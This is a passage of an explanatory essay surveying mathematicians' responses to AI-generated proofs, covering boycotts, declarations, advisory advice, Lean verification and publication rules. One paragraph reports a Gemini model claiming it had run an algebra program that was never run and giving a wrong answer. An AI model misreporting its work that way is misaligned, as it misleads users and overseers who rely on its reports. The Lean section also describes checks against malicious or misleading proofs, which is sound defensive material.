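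Only some of these claims come with an argument. The claim about later work is plausible because a reader who knows that someone once published a machine's proof has some reason to wonder about that person's next proof. However, once models can write convincing papers, readers have reason to wonder about everyone. People who disclosed their use of AI attract extra suspicion, while those who hid it keep their reputations. The mathematician in Jason Rute's story had already concluded this and did not want to admit taking an idea from a language model. Lazić's claim that skills decay without practice is also plausible, though the text contains no measurements.

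The claims about tenure and doctorates are made without evidence, and their exceptions cover many of the cases. Whether an AI user gets tenure depends on who sits on the committee, and Lazić's fourth principle is a promise to oppose such candidates. The prediction is therefore partly a statement of what Lazić and like-minded colleagues intend to do, and it could come true if enough of them do it.

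Most of the predictions can't be tested yet, but one case does not fit them well. Maier called Alpöge a serious number theorist in November, four months after Alpöge announced the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Lazić could answer that mathematicians committed to refusing AI no longer considered Alpöge serious.

Mathematicians do not fall neatly into two camps on AI. At the end of August, Allison (2026) wrote in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* that they had to decide both whether and how to work with the technology. Lazić thinks they cannot stay neutral for much longer. Yet many members of the largest organisation of AI's opponents in mathematics have not promised to stop using it.

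### From private refusal to organisation

A mathematician who follows Lazić's rules when others don't can end up at a disadvantage. Chu gives an example from an unfinished project. Another person who heard its main idea would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write up the result, and most people would think it bad taste to try. A leading model given the idea might do it for about $200. This makes sharing ideas risky, and mathematicians who don't use AI bear most of the risk.

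Chu wrote *Mathematicians need to act* on the day OpenAI announced the nonsofic group result, one of ten it released together. Chu understood the computing cost to be roughly $2,000. Chu wants mathematicians to decide collectively how their field uses AI, citing trade unions, which punish strike-breakers to keep their bargaining power. AI companies need mathematicians to validate proofs, certify write-ups and lend prestige, so mathematicians can bargain by withholding this help. Chu asks them not to work for AI companies, even unpaid, and to refuse free subscriptions and partnerships. Chu also wants those who still use language models to include the chat logs in their papers, and wants nobody to ask a model to prove a new theorem until the profession has firmer norms.

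Chu doubts that mathematicians generally have a duty to use AI to make progress as fast as possible, and borrows an analogy from Marcel Goh, another doctoral student. A doctor would be wrong not to use an AI tool that allowed twice as many diagnoses, and more accurate ones. It is much less clear that an artist must use a tool that finishes a week's commission in a day. Chu thinks most pure mathematicians are more like the artist, with exceptions such as people whose theorems could help to build quantum computers.

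In the first essay, Chu accepted that a field might vote to use AI on a famous conjecture, much as astronomers pool their money for a telescope. By *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, in August, Chu no longer thought this ethical and called for a moratorium on asking models for new theorems and a boycott of AI companies. The essay also lists ways to put pressure on the companies, such as demanding payment, keeping new mathematics out of training data, and deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to wreck the models. The last of these would be self-defeating, since human readers would have to sort through the same faulty papers.

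Chu concedes that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed and that people can lie about their use of AI. Chu considers the strongest rebuttal to be that a ban in the name of human understanding would itself hold understanding back. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* first suggests that people may lose interest in mathematics if machines do the creative part, but then grants that mathematicians will make less progress without AI, and rests the case on the ethics of helping AI companies. Someone who cares only about understanding could accept AI under conditions that protect it, so the demand for abstention depends on the further premise that the companies are doing something mathematicians should have no part in.

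On the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Chu (2026) wrote in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* that mathematicians were in some sense where they had been the day before, fairly sure that the hypothesis was true but unable to say how to prove it. The Lean community soon certified the proof, so mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but Chu's remark is still a fair description of what they understand.

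### The Association for Human Mathematics

About 150 mathematicians emailed Weinreich in the six weeks after the essay first circulated, and their emails led to the Association for Human Mathematics. More than 100 people launched it on 9 September 2026, and Chu sits on its organising committee. The association says that automated production and consumption of mathematics undermine the field's intellectual foundations, and that it strives "not to be complicit" in the AI industry's wider harms.

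Membership is free and public, and anyone in mathematical research from graduate level upwards can join. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page sets out two commitments that every member makes and one that is optional:

- **Required:** members do not work with commercial AI companies "by providing technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
- **Required:** members do not publish mathematical texts that AI models generated. This covers papers, reviews, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books.
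- **Optional:** members of the "AI-free caucus" do not use AI models in research. They find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools.

Members therefore do not have to avoid AI entirely. A member outside the caucus may ask a model for a proof, as long as the text they publish is their own. The commitments do not settle whether such a member could announce a famous theorem proved with a company's model, which might count as publicity. The French site Developpez.com wrongly announced in the headline *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* that more than a thousand mathematicians had pledged not to use AI in their research, when only the caucus had made that pledge.

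The association grew to about 700 members by late September and 808 in early October, of whom 532 belonged to the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The caucus's share stayed almost the same, at 66% and then 65%, so about a third of the members oppose the companies but have not pledged to give up the tools. By comparison, a September statement by a group of Fields medallists had drawn 8,000 signatures by late that month. It complained of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians but did not ask anyone to give up AI. Actu Alt Plus points out that membership is a public signature and does not bind any journal or university.

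The association has also tried to influence people outside it. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026) page called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It objected partly because a group of leading mathematicians who advise AI companies had asked the companies not to test advanced problems on internal models, and OpenAI had done so anyway while claiming legitimacy from the group.

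### Measures for departments, hiring and journals

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) said in its launch announcement that it was setting up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. Its founders and allies had already made several proposals.

| Area | Proposal | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Departments | Form a committee that regularly makes recommendations on AI use | Weinreich |
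| Departments | Adopt anti-AI policies for student work, and spend more on talks, seminars and conference travel | Weinreich |
| Hiring and promotion | Reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions | Weinreich |
| Hiring and promotion | Oppose candidates who use AI as a substitute for their own work | Lazić |
| Journals | Refuse to referee machine-written papers or to submit to journals with machine referees | Lazić |
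| Journals and preprints | Limit how many papers one person may release each year | *The AI dissenter viewpoint* |
| Journals | Recognise everyone who shows full understanding of a result as its co-owner | Weinreich |
| Funders and societies | Give grants, awards and conferences to human mathematics | Weinreich |

Reserved posts and extra credit for AI-free papers can reward candidates who lie, because a committee can rarely tell whether a candidate used AI and has to take their word. A limit on papers avoids this problem because an editor only has to count them. It would slow down an individual who uploads a paper every week, but not a company that publishes hundreds of manuscripts on its own website. The total could also still rise if more people began to submit.

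Weinreich proposes letting any mathematician claim co-ownership of a result, even years after publication, by showing the understanding now expected of an author. Some papers might have two or three co-owners and others hundreds. Journals would decide how to test understanding and would keep the records. A name on a paper would again show that the person understands the mathematics, an assurance that AI has taken away.

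The scheme would also take a lot of time, as Weinreich says, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. If such a course has 40 hours of lectures, testing a single co-owner takes more than twice the 15 hours that the worked example allowed for checking a paper. Weinreich answers that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have the time, and that it sounds like fun. The scheme would work just as well for a proof found by a machine. Weinreich offers it for a world where AI use has become mainstream, so it is a plan for what to do if the campaign to keep AI out fails.

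## The case for setting conditions on AI use

Many mathematicians think that AI use has already become normal and want rules for it. Most of their proposals would shift work on AI-generated papers from readers to authors. An author should check the proof, credit the earlier papers it draws on, say which tools they used and explain the argument.

### The Leiden Declaration

Sixteen participants in the September 2025 conference in Leiden spent eight months drafting the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, convened the group. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other writing project had involved so much debate for so short a text.

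The drafters list five values and five threats to them.

| What the drafters value | What they fear |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and understanding | AI tools produce plausible but unreliable arguments, and reviewers come under growing pressure |
| Results have named authors, who take credit and responsibility | Models use published ideas without citing them, and companies train models on work whose authors never agreed to it |
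| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding start to favour AI use, at the expense of people who lack access or object to the companies |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up expert judgement | Companies steer research towards problems that suit machines |

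The warning about unreliable arguments also applies to formal proofs, because errors can enter in translation between human language and code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose Lean and written versions do not match, is a later example. Portegies gives an older example of the secrecy that worries the drafters. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

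Individual mathematicians are asked to do the most. Each paper should include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used, cite earlier results precisely, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Authors who cannot trace where an idea came from should say so in print. The human authors remain entirely responsible for correctness and citations. People who cannot judge a proof cannot honestly take responsibility for it, so this last rule would exclude the submitters to the Erdős problems website who admitted they were not qualified to assess their own entries. It would not exclude Bui-Thanh, who caught the AI's false error bound.

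The drafters want mathematical societies to write policies on publishing and reviewing. These might require a human description of the central arguments in a machine-made proof, or an outside review before submission. They also want societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, support laboratories independent of industry, and get legal help for researchers who negotiate with companies. They want governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' rights and pay for public computing.

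The drafters' central request to companies is to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other when collaborating with them, and to leave employees free to criticise company policy. The drafters say companies want mathematics because a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so a company can give a model vast numbers of problems and get almost unlimited training feedback. Weinreich attributed the companies' interest to publicity. If the drafters are right, companies would have a reason to keep producing mathematics even if newspapers lost interest.

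The declaration had more than 130 signatories when it appeared on 2 June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Nine days later the number theorist Michael Harris, one of the drafters, reported more than 2,100 in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). The declaration's own page later listed 2,616 names. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, wrote the union's endorsement.

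### What signing commits a mathematician to

The declaration's supporters disagree about a good deal. In a press release on the website of the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), a British society, the number theorist Peter Scholze calls the declaration wonderful and says he works without AI and avoids AI-generated text as far as possible. The IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* also quotes support from Kevin Buzzard, who has spent years getting computers to check proofs. Lazić signed the declaration and then adopted much stricter rules.

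They could all support the same text partly because it leaves so much open to interpretation. Authors should supply formal proofs where "appropriate" and "consider" whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do. One signatory might name a model in a footnote, while another attaches the full chat logs, as Chu wants, and both could say they had disclosed their use of AI. Nobody checks whether signatories follow the recommendations, and someone who uploads a paper a week without following any of them has no reason to sign. The drafters expected others to fill in the details, and they invite professional organisations to add provisions. Unlike the declaration, a journal can enforce disclosure by making it a condition of publication.

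David Bachman, a mathematics professor who writes about AI, has a more specific complaint about credit. Mathematicians customarily cite the results they use directly, but not everything those results depend on. Suppose a machine uses a human's theorem A to prove theorem B, and another machine then uses B to prove theorem C. The paper on C cites B but not A, so the human gets no credit in it even though everyone followed the custom. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman expects this to happen more often as machines prove more theorems, and he sees nothing in the recommendations that would prevent it.

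Bachman's main objection concerns proofs that nobody can read. In June, Bachman asked whether mathematicians should reject a computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis if the shortest possible proof were 10 billion lines long. In November Alpöge released one with 17 million lines. The closest the declaration comes to an answer is its suggestion that policies might require a human description of the central arguments. Editors could disagree about whether a few pages on the proof's strategy meet that requirement, and a strict editor could use it to reject a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

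Bachman says the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. That seems unfair, because the drafters list understanding among those values, and an unreadable proof does not provide it. But they wrote as if a proof would normally provide both certainty and understanding, and they gave no guidance for proofs that provide only one.

### The Fields medallists' statement

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao, who signed the statement and posted it online, wrote that it came out of a week of discussions and that there had been no time for the kind of wide consultation the Leiden drafters had carried out. A few months earlier, Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI,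 as Joseph Howlett of Scientific American recalls in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

The medallists argue that solved problems are no longer a good sign of growing understanding. People who solved a famous problem almost always needed a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it was fit for a textbook. AI companies now use the same problems as a benchmark, but a model can solve one without any person learning the idea behind the solution. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" verdicts could destroy a rich source of new ideas. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work.

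The statement contains no specific rules. It calls on mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently but leaves open how. This vagueness may have helped it spread. It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), and nearly 8,000 by 22 September.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) tells a story that supports the signatories' side. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. In general, taking differences of nth powers n times gives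 the constant n!. The attempt failed, but years later it helped Gowers understand how taking differences affects polynomials.

Gowers disagrees with the claim that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding. That describes some mathematicians, but others, including him, want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. Problem-solvers could take the statement to mean that their temperament is wrong. The difference matters for any set of conditions, because a problem-solver may welcome a proof that a mathematician seeking understanding would find useless. It does not answer the complaint about missing citations and rushed papers, since these should annoy both groups.

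Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb. The comparison shows that one person need not understand all of a proof. But the people who wrote each part of the classification could explain it to others. A group of mathematicians studying a proof like Alpöge's would have to begin with parts that nobody has explained.

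### The Advisory Group's advice

The statement prompted one company, OpenAI, to respond. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer had signed the medallists' statement, so the group includes people on both sides of that disagreement.

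The group announced itself on 21 September with the urgent task of advising OpenAI on the release of mathematical results. On the same day, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* revealed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that companies can ignore the group and will try to use its words for publicity, but he thought it would be hypocritical to demand that companies behave better and then refuse to tell them how. Jérôme Buzzi replied under the post that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them.

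More than 600 people answered AGMAI's request for views. Its first advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest is for companies that continue. It says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the normal way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. The new rules are for results that nobody understands yet. Before releasing one, the company should search the literature, have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, and cite the first source of every idea, even one that its model found independently.

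The group wants companies to do the literature search and rewriting that mathematicians would otherwise have to do themselves, since a company can do much of both cheaply. It also wants companies to pay for the remaining human work without choosing who does it, and existing non-profit institutions to distribute the money.

OpenAI replied a week later, when it released its 722 manuscripts. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release as drawing on the group's advice. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI"验卷"* (2026) that about 42% of the main results came with Lean material. The table compares the advice with OpenAI's response.

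| The group's request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Refused: OpenAI calls such tests important for developing scientific tools |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking for a community-hosted one |
| Give the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing; the announcement gives no model name and mentions no prompts |
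| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones defeated the model | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Fund human understanding through independent non-profits | Promised workshops and conferences, then pledged money through a foundation |

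On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity that funds science, announced a $15 million grant programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company pledged $5 million, and Anthropic's share includes cash, computing and access to Claude. The foundation administers the grants, as the advisers had wanted.

The main shortage is probably of willing specialists rather than money. If an expert needs 15 hours to check a manuscript, as in the earlier worked example, checking all 722 would take about 10,800 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $1.1 million, a small part of the programme. But only a few specialists can check any given manuscript, and they may not want to. Explaining the proofs would also take much longer than checking them.

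OpenAI met some of the requests within weeks, mostly those that were easy to meet. This was still more than critics of voluntary rules might have expected. The company refused the request that would have restricted its research, which is partly why the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release. The advice at least gave critics a published standard for judging the company.

The refusal also leaves unequal access in place, which the advisers had warned could create a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else. Matteo Capucci, a mathematician who liked the advice, highlighted its point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. He also approved of the group's first inviting companies not to do such work at all (Capucci, 2026). Fair access would let more people compete with the companies, but it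 would also increase the number of AI-generated papers, so it needs to come with rules for individual users, and the group's advice contains few of them.

### Bans and hidden use

In *AI and Mathematical Research* (2026), Claudia Alfes, Thomas Nikolaus and Andreas Thom, mathematicians writing in Germany, argue that blanket bans will not stop AI use permanently and may push it into "opaque settings or other research communities". They propose nine principles that cover both individuals and companies. Thom's earlier work was among the sources of OpenAI's nonsofic group proof.

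If authors disclose that a model wrote a lemma, the referee knows to read it with particular care. Under a ban, authors who used a model anyway would not disclose it, and the referee would lose that warning. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but the mathematician in Jason Rute's story hid a model's contribution even without a ban. The argument applies to bans that a university or journal enforces, but it has little force against the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members choose to join.

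Several of the principles address problems that the other texts mostly leave out. One is the risk that a company will use an unpublished idea that a researcher types into its chatbot. Alfes and colleagues compare this with front-running in finance, where a broker who knows that a client is about to place a large order trades first. They want AI providers to keep researchers' inputs away from the providers' own research, with barriers that outsiders can audit. If a model can write up an idea as cheaply as Chu estimated, a company that saw the idea early could easily publish first. Alfes and colleagues also argue that nobody should be disadvantaged merely for not wanting to use particular AI systems, especially commercial ones.

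Alfes and colleagues also agree with Weinreich that a published theorem no longer proves its author's competence, and they conclude that committees should consider what each person contributed. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to start changing how they review and hire people. The participants admit that some of the changes may temporarily give faculty more work.

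Disclosure then has the same problem as Weinreich's extra credit for AI-free papers. If a committee gives less credit for a theorem that a model helped to prove, candidates have a reason to hide the model's help. A requirement for a formal proof does not depend on honesty in the same way, because a computer can check the proof regardless of who or what wrote it. The Harvard participants recommend that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of definitions and theorems these proofs use.

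## The case that the problem is verification, not the tools

Other mathematicians think a proof should meet the same standard whoever or whatever wrote it. People make mistakes too, and in the discussion among Lean users Buzzard attributed the gaps and errors in published mathematics to "just the fact that humans do mathematics". On this view, bad papers get through because nobody checks them well enough. Its supporters want mathematicians to improve the checking rather than give up AI tools, and the strictest check available is a proof assistant.

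### How Lean checks a proof

Consider the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, the proof is that if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). In Lean, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨m, hm⟩ => ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
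```

Everything before the sign := is the formal statement. It concerns two natural numbers, a and b. The assumption ha is that there exists (∃) a number k with a = 2k, and hb is the same assumption about b. The conclusion is that there exists a number n with a + b = 2n.

The last two lines are the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, called a proof term. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims. The Lean textbook chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* explains that proving that something exists requires an example and a proof that the example works. So ha contains a number k and a proof, hk, that a = 2k, while hb contains a number m and a proof, hm, that b = 2m. The last line takes these apart and builds the pair that the conclusion requires, with k + m as the example.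 The command rw then proves that this example works by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m and applying the distributive law, Nat.mul_add.

Commands like rw are tactics, small programs that write the tedious parts of a proof term. The kernel examines only the finished term. Here it substitutes k + m for n and checks, inference by inference, that the second half of the pair proves a + b = 2(k + m). If the author had chosen km instead of k + m, the second half would have to prove a + b = 2km. That is false for 2 + 4, where k = 1 and m = 2, so the kernel would reject the term. According to Lean's documentation, a faulty tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. This also holds when a language model writes the proof, because the check does not depend on who wrote it.

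*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is small and separate from the rest of Lean so that people can export finished proof terms and check them with other programs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one such program, which can recheck all of Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of definitions and theorems, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro also proved parts of the kernel correct.

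However, the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the 2 were missing from the conclusion in the example, the theorem would state only that a + b equals some number n. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of that, taking n to be a + b.

For most work among honest colleagues, it is enough that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. But Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and describes stricter checks for them.

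| Check | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Show that the kernel has accepted the proof | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Shows every axiom the proof relies on, normally just three standard ones | Catches extra assumptions and gaps in earlier results |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that added a theorem without the kernel's approval |
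| comparator | Builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares its theorem with a separately written statement | Catches code that changes what the statement means |

Even after the last check, one has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparator with its isolated environment, and the person who wrote the separate statement. These can fail, and release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any theorem until the developers fixed it on 28 July. A separate checker did not have the bug.

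### Ten verified papers a year

Mathematicians had reasons to want such a check long before language models. Riehl recalls in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that in 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After four years, 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all its computer calculations. Hales then launched a project to verify it formally, which took 11 years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, turned to formal proof after finding mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers.

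Kontorovich argues that a machine whose papers are right 99% of the time is not good enough. At 100 papers a day, it would produce 365 wrong ones a year, hidden among some 36,000 correct ones. Human papers contain errors too, but differences between authors help readers decide whom to trust, while the machine's papers would all come from a single source. Kontorovich would much rather have a system that produced ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof and a readable formal statement. Mathematicians could then build on all ten without rechecking the proofs.

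Kontorovich adds that even 99.999% accuracy would not help, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. This goes too far. In the earlier example of a paper that uses 50 theorems, the chance of relying on a false one would fall from about 40% to about 0.05%. Most mathematicians would accept that risk, and they probably accept larger ones from human papers. Someone who needs only one of the machine's theorems also has to check only one paper. The argument is much stronger for people who want to build on many results from a machine that still gets one paper in a hundred wrong.

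The trade-off between producing many papers and producing a few that are certain to be correct has also become less severe. When Kontorovich was writing in September 2025, Mathlib had about 2 million lines and could not even express most theorems in Kontorovich's field. Formalising a result took perhaps 10 or 100 times as long as writing it up normally. Fourteen months later, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean for a single theorem.

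Kontorovich expects mathematicians to adopt formal proof voluntarily, as they adopted LaTeX around 1990, once it became faster than writing by hand. Machines may also improve the mathematics people write. When Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, it searched simultaneously for a proof and a disproof of each draft lemma. It disproved "embarrassingly many" of them, and Kontorovich could usually see quickly which assumption was missing.

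Christian Szegedy, who leads the team behind an autoformalisation system called Gauss, told Kontorovich that mathematicians need not learn Lean. Szegedy argued that if a wrong definition matters, people will discover the mistake when they use it, as they have throughout the history of mathematics. Kontorovich disagrees and accepts personal responsibility for every formal statement, whoever translates it. One reason is a story he heard when DeepMind researchers visited the Institute for Advanced Study. They had asked an experimental version of the company's Gemini model for the genus of a curve, a whole number that describes its shape. Its output said the genus had been computed with a standard algebra program, but the program had never been run and the answer was wrong. Readers therefore have to run the proof checker themselves rather than rely on a model's output to know that a proof passed.

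### Riehl's rule and the double standard

Riehl would make formal proof a requirement for AI-written mathematics. As a journal editor in a field of long, technical papers, Riehl is extremely concerned about AI-generated "proofs". Under the norm that Riehl proposes, a machine-generated text counts as a proof only if it meets two conditions:

- It comes both as ordinary mathematical prose and as a formalisation of all its definitions, theorems and proofs.
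- The proof assistant has accepted the formalisation, and expert human referees have vetted both versions.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails the first condition because it has no readable text, even though mathematicians now know the theorem to be true. In *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane sensibly treats the rule as a policy about which arguments to accept rather than a definition of proof. On this reading, a journal could decline the code as a finished contribution without doubting the theorem.

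Among the Lean users, Timothy Chow's first worry was that Riehl was applying a double standard, since people could still publish without formalising anything. Riehl replied that the higher standard was deliberate. Human authors have more evidence for a theorem than they put on the page, so they can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. Blanchard (2025) raised the same proposal among category theorists in *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, where Matteo Capucci added that mathematicians train under people whom others trust and risk their reputations when they publish, while machines do neither and produce too much for anyone to check by hand.

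These are good reasons to trust an unchecked human proof more than an unchecked machine proof, but they are weaker once a competent person has spent months checking the machine proof. Jason Rute asked about authors who fully understand a proof that a model found. Riehl answered that a lot depends on how easy the argument looks in hindsight, and that a simple lemma could probably appear in ordinary prose.

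It is also hard to say which proofs the rule covers, because some are partly human and partly machine-made. Chow sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof of a conjecture in combinatorics, although the proof relied on a computer algebra file and on a crucial component that Chow had to request from an author by email. Chow also pointed out that if admitting to AI use means "months of hard labor" with a proof assistant, most people will lie about it. Tao suggested, and Riehl supported, a milder rule under which authors formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and take the lemmas it needs from the existing literature.

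Requiring formal proofs from everyone would solve both problems, because an editor would no longer need to know who or what wrote a paper. Capucci expects formalisation to become the gold standard for publication, and it is taking less human labour as models learn to do it. But a universal rule would be hardest on mathematicians who refuse to use AI, because they would have to formalise their papers by hand. In Blanchard's thread, the mathematician John Baez was glad that being retired would spare him from any such rule. He finds computer syntax dull and thinks that important errors get caught eventually.

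Amateurs can now easily produce formal mathematics. Eric Vergo, a former Apple engineer who also took part in the Lean discussion, spent about 100 hours prompting Claude to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in algebra. All of it passed Lean's checks, but Vergo did not know enough mathematics to say whether the theorem meant what it was supposed to mean.

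Kim Morrison, another Lean user, responded by proposing a layout for such projects. One short file would contain only the theorem's statement, written in terms already defined in Mathlib, and a second would contain only the line that links the statement to its proof. A reviewer could read the first file and let the computer check the rest, including thousands of lines of generated code. This works only if Mathlib has all the necessary definitions, and Morrison would want a person to add any that are missing.

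### Tao's position

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026), Tao asks readers to assume, whether or not they like it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, rather than arguing about what AI can do. After the proofs of that autumn, few readers should find this hard to assume.

Solving problems used to advance mathematicians' other goals too, such as building theories and training students. Tao warns that solving them may no longer be a safe measure of progress, because a measure stops being useful once people pursue it for its own sake. AI makes this more likely, since models are good at producing text that merely looks right and companies profit from results they can advertise.

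Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and corrects it repeatedly until he reaches the five stages from first proof to textbook. Pursuing the original goal alone produces wrong proofs, and even with verification, nobody may understand the correct proofs that result.

The essay predicts a backlog at each stage, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Proofs will arrive faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Volunteer referees will receive more readable papers than they can review, and more papers will be published than mathematicians can absorb into the theory. On Tao's analysis, the case for better checking has a weakness, because faster verification shortens the first backlog but adds to the second.

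Tao proposes shifting prestige from proving a theorem first to explaining, refereeing and refining proofs, a change Weinreich doubted would work. Tao would also let journals use AI to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, much as they now screen for plagiarism, but would keep human referees.

Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with proper credit. Unlike Riehl's rule, this treats human and machine proofs alike, and it doesn't require anyone to admit to using AI. An author who had really learned the proof from a model could pass, but Vergo, who did not understand the proof techniques Claude had used, would fail. This test would also take far less time than Weinreich's proposal for co-owners.

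### Experimenting with the tools

Jarod Alper, a mathematician at the University of Washington, thinks mathematicians should also learn the tools by using them. *Embracing AI and Formalization* (Alper, 2025) argues that change is coming whether or not it is in mathematicians' interest, so they should get involved now and decide how computers enter their profession instead of leaving it to corporations, deans or funding agencies. Weinreich would call this determinism. Both want mathematicians in charge, but Alper assumes that people who use the tools will have a say in how they develop. OpenAI refused its advisers' request that would have restricted its research, which suggests that this influence is limited.

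Alper sees formal proof as a check on models that make things up convincingly, and as a way to improve papers. If an author submitted Lean code with a paper, referees would confirm that the code proves what the paper claims, then spend their time on the explanation instead of checking the details. Alper works in a technical part of algebraic geometry and admits that most papers there, including Alper's own, contain errors, though usually minor ones.

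The essay draws on an undergraduate programme, the eXperimental Lean Lab, which began in spring 2022 and ran more than 30 projects in three years. Groups of two to four students formalised results ranging from Fibonacci identities to Hilbert's basis theorem, a standard result in algebra. Alper found that students should already know the mathematics well, because learning it and formalising it at the same time is too hard. Formalising a statement often exposed a gap in a student's understanding, which the student then had to fill. This partly answers Weinreich's claim that people understand best what they write, since people can write formal proofs too. But students get that benefit only if they do the formalising themselves, and autoformalisation does it for them.

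### AI review and open discussion

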